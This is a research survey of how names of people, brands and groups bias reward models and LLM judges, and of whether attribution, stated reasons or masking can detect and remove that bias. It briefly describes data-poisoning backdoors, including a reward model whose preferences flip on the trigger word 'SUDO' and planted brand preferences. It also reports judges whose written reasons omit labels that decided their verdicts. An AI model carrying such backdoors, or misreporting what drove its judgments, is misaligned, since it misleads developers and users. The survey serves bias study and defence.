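One-word answers of this kind are rare in practice. Elle tested seven reward models on more realistic answers. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim seen fleeing from an explosion and asks who likely planted the bomb. The possible answers are the Christian, the Muslim, or that nobody can tell. All three answers respond to the same prompt, so GRPO would not cancel a higher reward for blaming the Muslim. Elle found that the models rewarded stereotypes on questions like this, though the models did not all reward the same stereotypes.

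### Identical answers from different people

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) started an answer with a short statement about its author, such as "I am a woman." They trained their own reward models on public data, including posts from a Reddit legal-advice forum, where readers' votes served as preferences. The table shows the results when a reward model built on Llama 2 7B compared two answers that were identical apart from the statement.

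| Statement before one copy | Statement before the other copy | How often the first copy won |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The 98.8% partly reflects a preference for any personal statement, since "I am a man." also scored higher than no statement. Comparing women with men avoids that problem, but the 90.5% measures only how often the reward was higher. A bonus of 0.01 points could produce the same percentage as a bonus of 1 point.

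Kumar and colleagues added the statements to pairs of different answers to see whether the bonus could outweigh real differences in quality. Without the statements, the model ranked the answer readers preferred above the other in 79% of pairs. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the preferred answer was attributed to "a man" and the other to "a woman", and rose by 6 points when the attributions were swapped. On a forum about human resources, the first arrangement reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

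The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on any of the four Reddit forums favoured women over men. Models trained on data from Anthropic, which had machine-written answers, mostly scored an answer higher when it made no statement about gender, and they often favoured "I am white." over "I am black." Kumar and colleagues suggest that such statements look unnatural in a chatbot's answer. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a bias from someone else's reward model.

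These reward models read both answers together, but many others score each answer separately, so the figures may not apply to those. Kumar and colleagues infer that the bias could spread to a chatbot trained with these reward models, but they did not train one to check.

### Does the preference come from the raters or from pretraining?

Kumar and colleagues also asked several language models to choose between the same answers before any reward training. The models' patterns of preference differed, but became similar after training on the same forum data, so the researchers concluded that most of the bias came from the data.

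Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the preference data and training method were identical, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models.

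The two results are compatible if preference data mainly change the preferences they contain information about, though neither experiment tested this explanation. Forum votes may contain a lot of information about how readers respond to personal statements but little about whether freedom is better than love. Most brands and people probably appear in few preference pairs, so a reward model's response to them may come mainly from pretraining.

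### A difference between groups that grew in training

Demir and colleagues tested both a reward model and a model trained on its scores. They took answers that mentioned neither race nor gender and scored each under two prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. On average, the same answer scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and about 0.24 points higher when it described a man rather than a woman.

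GRPO cancels that difference, because every answer to a given prompt receives it. But answers that a model had written for the white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under that prompt than under the Black prompt, while answers written for the Black prompt scored only 0.15 points higher under the white one. The average of the two gains is the shared 0.24. With that subtracted, each set of answers scored slightly better, by 0.09 points, under the prompt it was written for. The corresponding bonus for gender was 0.15 points.

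These bonuses depend on the content of the answer, so they do not cancel out. A model can get a higher reward by writing one kind of answer for men and another for women, even when the same answer would suit both.

Demir and colleagues then used this reward model to train a small Qwen model with GRPO, only on requests that should get the same answer for both groups. They had first fine-tuned the Qwen model on conversations that did not mention people, so that it would start with as little difference between the groups as possible.

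The trained model's answers earned higher rewards on ordinary requests, but its yes-or-no decisions differed more by people's race and gender. AI judges also found that its answers to different groups differed more in substance, tone and the ability they assumed, and contained more needless remarks about race or gender. In another test, a program took answers written for one group and swapped in the words for the other. At the start of training, the reward model scored these swapped answers about as high as answers written for the group in the prompt. By the end, it scored the answers written for that group clearly higher.

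The result links a measured bias in a reward model to growing differences in a trained model, but it does not prove that the bias caused all of them. Proving that would require a second run with a reward model that lacked the bonuses. Training objectives designed to counter the bonuses slowed the growth of the differences, which is evidence that the bias contributed. The experiment involved only one reward model and one small language model, and the reported gap in decisions comes from explicit descriptions, not names.

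BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not show the deterioration, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that training had done no harm.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with preference labels that contained a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. A reward built from written criteria, each scored separately, passed much less of it on to the trained model.

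### Brands and named people

The evidence that a reward model can pass a preference about a brand or person to a model trained on its scores comes from preferences that researchers planted. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a planted preference for how a model mentions entities such as Coca-Cola and Pfizer can pass from preference data to a reward model and then to the trained model. No published study seems to have traced a naturally learned preference for a brand or person from a reward model into a trained model.

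Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a less direct route, in which raters need not favour the name. They deliberately built models whose better answers also tended to promote Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, the share that promoted the brand rose. They tested brands only with this kind of selection, and their experiments that changed a model's weights used the word "AI" instead.

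The AI rater in those experiments did not favour the word "AI" when two answers were otherwise similar, but the reward model trained on its choices did. The word had appeared in the better answers, so the rater's choices were consistent with a preference for either the word or the quality. Other reward models that did not favour the word still selected more answers containing it, because those answers were better. A developer could remove the extra score a reward model gives to a brand name and still end up with a chatbot that promotes the brand.

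Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link between quality and a name arises in ordinary training. It could arise if a model knows more about well-known products, because its answers about them would tend to be more detailed and raters may prefer those answers for the detail. Parikh found that training on preferences changed which brands three open models recommended, but this finding does not establish whether a bonus for the names caused the change.

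### When an AI model supplies the choices

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters, or alongside them, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). An AI rater compares two answers, and its choices train the reward model just as a person's would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue at a much lower cost.

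Name effects in AI judges can therefore enter at the start of the process. In Chu and Hou's experiment, models chose a known brand over an invented one about 95% of the time when the products were otherwise identical. If an AI rater chose between product recommendations the same way, a reward model trained on its choices would minimize its loss by giving the known brand a bonus of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ points, about seven times the bonus in the GRPO example. Real answers would rarely be so evenly matched, and nobody has tested whether models apply the same preference when they rate answers instead of products.

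Some human preferences cancel out. If half the raters favour Nike and half favour Adidas, the reward model won't learn to score either name higher. A single AI rater may favour the same brand every time, and collecting more choices from it would only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" for this reason. The difference between human and AI raters is smaller for famous brands, which many human raters may also favour.

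Using several AI raters would help only where their preferences differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges had similar preferences for surface features such as a structured layout, and that their choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper did not examine names, but all three models in Chu and Hou's experiment favoured the known brand.

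The rater can also be the model in training. Gaebler and colleagues had each of three models rank candidate answers, fitted a reward to its rankings, and then trained the same model on the answers that scored highest. If the model already favours a brand, its rankings can add that preference to the reward, and no other rater is involved to correct it.

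## Can explanations show that a name decided the verdict?

An entity swap shows only the effects of names a tester thinks to try. A moderation team may have thousands of names in its data, and a user whose comment was removed wants to know what decided that one verdict. An explanation could help both, either by showing which words changed the score or by giving the judge's stated reasons.

### Deleting a name and dividing up the score

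Feature attribution divides a model's output among parts of its input. The simplest way to do this is to delete one part of the text and measure how much the score changes. Suppose a comment contains a politician's name and an insult, and a classifier gives these toxicity scores.

| What the comment contains | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| The name | 0.2 |
| The insult | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

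Deleting the name from the full comment lowers the score by 0.4, and deleting the insult lowers it by 0.7. Those effects add up to 1.1, but the two cues together raise the score by only 0.8. The name adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 next to the insult, so 0.3 of the score depends on having both. Deleting either cue removes that 0.3, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. To calculate it, a tester adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each part contributes. The name contributes 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, for an average of 0.25. The insult contributes 0.4 or 0.7, for an average of 0.55. The two values add up to exactly 0.8. With $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

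$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score of a text that contains only the parts in $S$, and the sum covers every set $S$ that leaves out part $i$.

Now suppose the full comment scores 0.7 with another politician's name. The swap effect is 0.2, so the same name has three different numbers.

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
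|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.4 | How much lower would the score be if the comment named nobody? |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | How much of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is the name's share? |
| Swap effect | 0.2 | How much lower would the score be if the comment named the other politician? |

Only the swap compares two people. The other name also raises the insult's score, from 0.5 to 0.7, so half of the 0.4 is an effect that both names share. That half may be reasonable, because an insult aimed at a particular person is more hostile than one aimed at nobody. Attribution can also miss a difference between the names. If the first name had no effect on the score and the second lowered it, attribution would give the first name zero, but a swap would still change the score.

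Whether the name decided the verdict also depends on the threshold. A site that hides comments scoring 0.75 or more would hide this comment but leave up the version with the other name. At a threshold of 0.6, it would hide both. The Shapley value can't show whether the name decided the verdict, because subtracting it from the comment's score gives 0.65, which is not the score of any version of the comment.

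Deleting a name can also fail to reveal its effect. If a comment identifies someone by both name and job title, and either is enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, deleting only one leaves the score at 0.9. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.4, half of the 0.8 increase. A tester who uses deletion should therefore remove every reference to the person at once.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the length of the text. Twenty words have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Many combinations are broken sentences, and a model may respond to the gaps. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) note in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees assume a model always returns the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. A name that has no effect on a judge model's verdict can therefore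 get a nonzero value by chance.

### Names that SHAP found in a disinformation detector

González Silot and colleagues used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, to find names such as "Rwanda". They worked with three collections of tweets about COVID-19, labelled true or fake: Constraint (10,700 tweets), CTF (about 45,000) and COVID-19 Fake News (about 21,000).

They first used SHAP to analyse a detector trained on Constraint and found high weights on stray symbols and the placeholder for web links. They deleted links, hashtags, emoticons and user names and retrained the detector. In the second analysis, names of countries and companies stood out. They then used a name-recognition program to replace each name with its category (person, organisation, place or miscellaneous) and retrained the detector again.

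To see whether this helped, they trained detectors on each collection, with and without the whole clean-up, and tested them on all three. The table shows the macro F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| CTF | CTF | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.1 | 66.3 |
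| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.1 | 90.3 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.2 | 52.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.4 | 66.7 |

González Silot and colleagues report an average relative improvement in F1 of 65.78% across the six tests on a collection that the detector had not trained on. Because the change is relative, the rise from 26.1 to 66.3 counts as 154%. Average F1 rose by 19.6 points, from 37.2 to 56.8. They also mistakenly list the rise from 31.0 to 41.9 as 1.29%, when it is about 35%. Correcting that raises the average improvement to about 71%.

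More than two thirds of the gain in points comes from the two tests on Constraint. A detector that gave every Constraint tweet the same label would score 32 to 34, so the original scores of about 26 mean that some cues were leading to the wrong label.

The 65.78% measures the whole clean-up, including the removal of links and hashtags, and no external result isolates the effect of replacing names. The only step-by-step figures are for Constraint's own test tweets, where F1 fell from 98.4 to 97.8 after the first clean-up and to 96.3 after names were replaced too. According to the description of the COVID-19 Fake News collection, its creators had already removed links, hashtags and emojis, so replacing names was probably the main change to its training data. The detector's score on that collection fell by almost nine points, which suggests that it had relied heavily on names. But González Silot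 and colleagues say that the collection contained hashtags and links, so removing those may also have contributed to the drop.

SHAP alone could not show that the detector was wrong to use these names. In a tweet saying that Bolivia had approved chlorine dioxide for use against COVID-19, SHAP gave "Bolivia" a lot of weight. But the country is part of the claim, which could be true of Bolivia and false of Peru. Replacing "Bolivia" with "Peru" would have shown whether the detector treated the two countries differently, but González Silot and colleagues did not try such swaps. Their chart of influential words also does not show the direction of each word's influence, so "Rwanda" may have pushed some tweets towards "true" and others towards "fake".

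### Do a judge's written reasons mention the cue?

Asking a judge model for its reasons takes much less work than scoring hundreds of altered texts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether those reasons reveal a label's influence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which text was better in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dated them to 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the two labels in each pair and measured the change in how often each judge chose the first text.

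GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. The shift between the labels "expert" and "unknown source" was 18 points. Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, in favour of stories labelled as human-written rather than machine-written. No label appeared in either judge's stated reasons in any condition.

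Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The shifts averaged about 18 points for factual answers, where the labels appeared in about 10% of the judges' explanations, and about 23 points for stories, where they appeared in about 2%. Shifts for gender were no larger than 6 points, and those for ethnicity were small and inconsistent.

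These averages include reasons for verdicts that the label did not affect, so even a completely open judge would not mention the label every time. A shift of 30 points across 100 pairs means that at least 30 pairs changed verdict, and the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs. An open judge would therefore mention the label in at least 30 of the 200 reasons, or 15%. The last column applies this rule to some of the results.

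| Judge | Labels and texts | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label | Minimum for an open judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950, factual answers | 30 | 0% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950, stories | 71 | 0% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or AI, stories | 45 | 1.5% | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated, stories | 74 | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 or 1950, factual answers | 32 | 57% | 16% |
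| Qwen3 235B | Black or white, factual answers | 3 | 46% | 2% |

In the first four rows, the judges' reasons left out a label that had decided many of their verdicts. In the fifth, Qwen3's reasons often did mention the date, so "never admits" is too strong. The last row shows the opposite problem, with nearly half of Qwen3's reasons mentioning the author's ethnicity even though swapping the labels hardly changed how often it chose the first answer.

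The prompt may have encouraged the judges to leave the label out of their reasons. It told them to consider qualities such as correctness and clarity, so mentioning the label would have shown that they hadn't followed the instructions. It also asked for the choice before the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice.

Those experiments used labels instead of names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) included names in a test that asked seven models to decide whether to interview job candidates and explain their reasoning. Changing details such as first names or pronouns shifted the share of candidates chosen by about 3 to 5 percentage points, in favour of women and people with Black-sounding names. The researchers counted an effect as unmentioned if the models gave the detail as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision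 had changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues' measure is stricter than an average over all reasons, but it includes decisions that changed by chance. If 10% of decisions change by chance and the name adds only a few percentage points, most of the changed decisions have nothing to do with the name, and the model has no reason to mention it in those cases. The result therefore shows that someone who read only the reasons could have missed the name's effect, but it doesn't prove that the models concealed anything.

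Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. For one race-related detail, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But when it assessed loans, it sometimes mentioned such a detail and called it irrelevant. A tester has to distinguish a reason from a passing mention, and even a stated reason may not have influenced the verdict.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Qwen3.5-9B credited the hint in 22.5% of its explanations and Gemma 4 12B in 12%, after an adjustment for changes due to chance.

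Their remedy is to hold the judge to its explanation. A second model removes everything from the question that the explanation did not cite, and the judge answers again without seeing its first response. If the judge never cites the author's name as a reason, its final verdict is based on a text without the name. On questions from BBQ, this cut the number of unmentioned influences on Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. It did not reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different things each time. The method also does not remove a name that the judge cites as a reason.

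### Looking for names inside reward models

Many reward models return only a number, so there are no written reasons to check. Researchers have tried to explain these scores by looking inside the models, but a component that contributes a lot to a score does not necessarily control it.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found in two reward models that a component's contribution to the reward can be a poor guide to its causal effect. The reward is a weighted sum of a model's final internal state, so it divides exactly into contributions from the model's 64 main components, a contribution from the initial encoding of the input, and a constant. Nadaf compared the components' contributions with the effect of replacing each component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, a component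 in the last layer made the largest contribution, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact figures mean little, but the mismatch was clear in these examples.

Sparse autoencoders offer smaller and more specific parts to test. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them to find features that respond to formatting. They made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, in which only one answer had Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists. They selected the ten features that most consistently became more active with the formatting, and switched those features off while six reward models scored other answers.

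When a plain correct answer was compared with a well-formatted wrong one, this raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average. When the correct answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, because the shortcut had been helping. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only about one point. A similar test with polite phrases also worked. Adding them to the worse answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off the related features raised it to 66.0%.

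*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test closer to a name effect. One of its four reward models was trained on poisoned data, so adding the word "SUDO" to the user's request could reverse its preference between two answers. A classifier using the sparse features identified 92.7% of cases correctly on one dataset, compared with 54.3% for a classifier using the model's ordinary internal state. The features also located the trigger word. They located added phrases, such as a false safety warning, about as well, but their results were more scattered when a paraphrase had changed many words.

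Sparse features can therefore identify a particular word that changes a reward, at least when researchers have planted the word and have examples with and without it. None of these experiments tested the names of people, brands or groups, and other recent work on reward models has not done so either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and the styles of particular models, using a simpler method without sparse features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports that one reward model may favour "polished or prestigious language", which refers to wording, not the prestige of a named source.

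Names may be harder to handle than formatting. Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in the second to fourth layers, where models process the surface of a text. Their autoencoders worked well only in the first ten layers, because reward training had changed the later ones too much. If a brand's reputation affects the reward in later layers, this method would miss it. Switching off a feature for "Nike" could also stop the model from detecting that an answer was about the wrong company, and it would not remove a bias involving Adidas. A more general feature for familiar names, like those Ferrando and colleagues found in ordinary language models, might be a better target.

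Descriptions of features can also mislead. Sun and colleagues found a feature that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic description is of passages highlighting key attributes. *SparseRM* (2025) relies on descriptions from the same website to conclude that some features in a preference model represent untrue remarks or disagreement. A feature described as "trusted brands" might respond to capital letters instead, and only changing the names in the text would reveal the mistake.

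### From a suspect name to a confirmed effect

Attribution is most useful for deciding which names to swap. Suppose a site's comments contain 2,000 names. A swap test of one name, with 150 comments and four runs of each version, takes 1,200 scores, so testing every name would take 2.4 million. Deleting each name from 20 comments takes 40 scores per name, or 80,000 for all of them. Running full swap tests on the 50 names with the largest effects then adds 60,000.

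The tester should swap names in new comments, because some names will have reached the top of the list by chance. The tester should also swap a few names from the bottom of the list. If those swaps have clear effects, the search is missing some names that matter, such as names whose scores differ from other names' scores but not from the score with no name. The tester can add names that appear in the judge's written reasons, but shouldn't remove a name just because the judge didn't mention it.

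The search is unnecessary for the user whose comment disappeared, because the comment contains only a few names. The tester can swap several comparable names into that comment and score each version repeatedly. The choice of name decided the verdict if the site would hide the comment with the original name but leave it up with the others. If the site would hide every version, the choice of name did not decide the verdict.

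## Does hiding the names solve the problem?

If names change a judge's verdicts, a developer can mask the names, which means hiding them before the judge reads the text. The simplest method is to delete them. Other methods replace them with placeholders or invented names, or rewrite the whole text so that nothing identifies anyone. The table applies each method to a headline about Microsoft from *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023).

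| Method | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| None | "Halo Infinite" delayed, will not debut with new Xbox; Microsoft stock slips |
| Deletion | Delayed, will not debut with new; stock slips |
| Placeholders | Product A delayed, will not debut with new Product B; Company A stock slips |
| Invented names | "Iron Lantern" delayed, will not debut with new Kestro; Tarvane stock slips |
| Full rewriting | A company's shares fell after it postponed a product that was due to launch alongside its new device |

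Deleting names breaks the sentence, but replacing each one with its own placeholder keeps it intact and lets readers tell the names apart. Glasserman and Lin instead replaced both "Xbox" and "Microsoft" with the same nonsense word, "Blahblahblah". Their program also left "Halo Infinite" in place, so anyone who knows the game could still identify the company.

Invented names read more naturally, but a model may treat Tarvane as a small, unknown firm. The models in Chu and Hou's experiment preferred known brands to invented ones. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes a variant that substitutes similar details from a different text. Microsoft might become Sony, but the model's associations with Sony could affect the verdict instead.

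Full rewriting also hides that the products are a game and a console. Few companies make consoles, so that detail alone nearly identifies Microsoft, but the judge needs it to tell how important the delay is.

### Memory and distraction in a trading test

Investors often test a trading method on past news. If a language model reads the news, the test is hard to interpret, because the model's training text may include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin distinguished two ways a company's name could affect the result. Look-ahead bias comes from specific knowledge of what followed the headline. The distraction effect comes from general knowledge of the company, which interferes with the model's reading of the headline.

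One of their examples is a neutral headline that Google will announce its quarterly earnings tomorrow. A model with look-ahead bias might call it bad news because the earnings turned out to be poor, while a distracted model might call it good news because Google did well that year.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 judged whether headlines from 2015 to 2022 were good or bad news for a company's shares, with the company's name and main products either shown or masked. The trading strategy bought the shares for a day after good news and bet against them after bad news. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so look-ahead bias was possible only for headlines up to then. If $L$ is the effect of look-ahead bias on returns and $D$ is the effect of distraction, then

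$$\text{return with names} - \text{return with names masked} = L + D$$

Knowing the next day's price can only help, so $L$ is at least zero before the cutoff and zero after it. The table shows average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names masked | $L + D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies of all sizes | Before cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | −5.9 |
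| Large companies | Before cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | −3.1 |
| Companies of all sizes | After cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | +5.2 |
| Large companies | After cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | −6.2 |

Before the cutoff, masking raised returns for both sets of headlines. Because $L$ can't be negative, $D$ must have been negative and larger in magnitude than any look-ahead bias. The evidence is not strong, since only the second row is statistically significant at the 5% level.

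$D$ also includes knowledge of events well after the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown and good news when it was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal fell through six months later. GPT-3.5 may have learned about the failure from its training data.

Masking mostly made GPT-3.5 more cautious, so the higher returns also don't mean that it judged individual headlines more accurately. For large companies before the cutoff, masking cut its wrong calls from 16% to 13% of headlines and its right calls from 17% to 13%.

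### Gains for politicians and for text similarity

Invented names gave a clearer improvement in sentiment analysis. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* replaced the names of real politicians with fictional ones. The labels became much more consistent from name to name and, in most combinations of model and language, slightly more accurate.

Some differences remained. The models rated women's names slightly higher than men's (+0.03 compared with −0.01) and tended to rate Russian and other non-Western names lower. Invented names still suggest a gender and an origin, and placeholders would remove those cues too.

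Deleting names has helped with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Search engines and plagiarism checkers compare embeddings to find similar texts. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compared a story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird with two others, one in which Jelani feeds the bird and one in which Alejandro hunts it for food. Of 14 embedding models, 13 rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories about feeding the bird.

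The researchers wrote ten sets of texts like this and measured how often a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with the same names. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, deleting the names raised that rate from 21% to 100%. Deleting names worked better than replacing them with placeholders for nine of the 14 models and worse for three, but ten sets are too few to show which method is better.

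They had also designed those texts to mislead the models. On 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated, the gains were much smaller. The correlation between the OpenAI model's scores and people's ratings rose from 0.366 to 0.382, and for one other model it fell from 0.359 to 0.322. Deleting names may hide real errors in these summaries, because a summary that credits the wrong person looks the same as a correct one once the names are gone.

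### What masking removes besides the name

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, argue that a name can be part of what a text means. An annual profit of $10 million, for example, would be disastrous for Apple but excellent for a company that had never made a profit. They tested this on 2,488 earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within a year.

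All the calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. If masking made its estimates worse, it had to be because the text had lost useful information. Wu and colleagues tried two methods, both of which also masked other details such as numbers. One used numbered placeholders. The other masked the text, then rewrote it if another model could still identify the company or the date.

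The next table shows how many percentage points the actual risk of a downgrade rose when the model's estimate rose by one standard deviation. A larger figure means a more informative estimate.

| What the model read | Rise in downgrade risk |
|---|---|
| Original text | 6.1 |
| Placeholders for everything except numbers | 5.8 |
| Placeholders for everything except people and organisations | 5.8 |
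| Placeholders for everything except places | 4.9 |
| Placeholders for everything | 4.7 |
| Masked and rewritten text | 4.9 |

These figures have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the exact differences are uncertain. But when Wu and colleagues used the estimates from the original and fully masked texts together, the masked ones added no detectable information.

The second row is the most relevant to name shortcuts. Hiding the names but keeping the numbers lowered performance by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for masking everything. Much of the larger drop therefore came from masking names and numbers together. A developer who only wants to stop a judge from reacting to a company's reputation can leave the numbers in.

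To see what had changed, Wu and colleagues asked the model to score ten aspects of credit risk and quote a passage to support each score. For competitive position, the model quoted only about a third of the original passages again after masking. Even when it quoted the same passage, it usually gave a more pessimistic score without the names and numbers. The researchers calculated that about 60% of the loss came from the model reading the same evidence differently, and the rest from it choosing other evidence.

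They found little sign that masking had removed look-ahead bias in return. If the model had memorised downgrades, its estimates should have been more informative for calls from the year before the cutoff, but they were not. The result held when they shortened the forecast from a year to three months. This does not rule out memorisation in other tasks, or memorisation of older, better-known events.

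Masking people's names also did not help on a task about political interviews. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a small language model to classify American presidents' answers as clear replies, ambivalent replies or open refusals. Its F1 score was 58.5 with names, 57.0 when one placeholder replaced every name, and 56.6 when each person had a numbered placeholder.

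Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so these results show neither a gain nor harm from masking. Names can be useful evidence here, because an answer about someone other than the person in the question may be an evasion. Numbered placeholders should preserve that clue, but Sage and Greco's program matched names only by spelling and could make mistakes. They note that masking might still help with other speakers or sources, where associations from the training interviews may no longer hold.

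### Recognising a company without its name

Masking can fail when a model infers the missing name from the rest of the text, which researchers call re-identification. After Wu and colleagues put placeholders in the earnings calls, GPT-4o-mini still named the right company in 67% of them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a masking method for trading decisions that replaces "Tesla" with a numbered placeholder, but the prompt still gives the date and a summary of recent prices. A model that has memorised share prices might identify the company from those details.

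In 2025, Engelberg and colleagues proposed a stricter method called entity neutering. A language model masks every term related to the company and paraphrases the text, and the process repeats until a separate model can no longer identify the company. After they applied it to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than by chance. Wu and colleagues' rewriting method follows the same design with at most three rounds, and it left 9% of company names identifiable.

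*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that removing identifying details worked much less well on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls. One edited statement mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division and design centres, but no names, figures, places or dates. GPT-4o still correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

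Those companies are far better known than most in Wu and colleagues' sample, and GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. Either difference could explain the higher rate. Models from late 2026 are stronger still, so a developer should test the masked texts on a model at least as capable as the judge.

Even if no model can identify the company, outside knowledge may still affect the verdict. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a cheerful 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained on later text may classify the article as negative because of the 2008 financial crisis, without recognising any particular company.

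Masking a company's name may weaken a shortcut even when the model could name the company if asked. The masked Allergan headline still mentioned Pfizer and the $160 billion price, which would be enough for many readers to identify the deal. Yet hiding the word "Allergan" reversed GPT-3.5's verdict.

### Why studies disagree about entity neutering

Engelberg and colleagues found that sentiment from the original and neutered articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted share returns about equally well. They used a different task from Wu and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues also measured sentiment, and a one-standard-deviation rise in it was associated with a return 2.49 percentage points higher on the original calls and 2.33 points higher on the rewritten ones, a drop of 6%. For credit downgrades, the drop was about 20%. On news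 headlines, where they tested only placeholders, masking had little effect on how well sentiment explained returns.

The results are therefore consistent if masking affects sentiment less than it affects judgments about a company's finances. The 90% figure also covers only articles whose companies the models could no longer identify after masking. That probably excludes many articles about famous companies, whose names carry the most associations.

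The studies disagree about how to interpret the remaining difference between original and neutered text. Engelberg and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. In Glasserman and Lin's terms, the difference is $L + D$, where $L$ is look-ahead bias and $D$ is any other effect of the names. The bound holds if names provide useful context, because $D is then positive and look-ahead bias is smaller than the difference. If names distract the model, $D$ is negative and the bound fails. Glasserman and Lin measured a difference of −5.9, which can't be an upper bound because look-ahead bias is never below zero.

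Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions on text from after the model's training, where $L$ is zero and $D$ accounts for the whole difference. The same check works for a judge model. If masking makes its verdicts less accurate on new texts, the names were providing useful information.

### When masking is suitable

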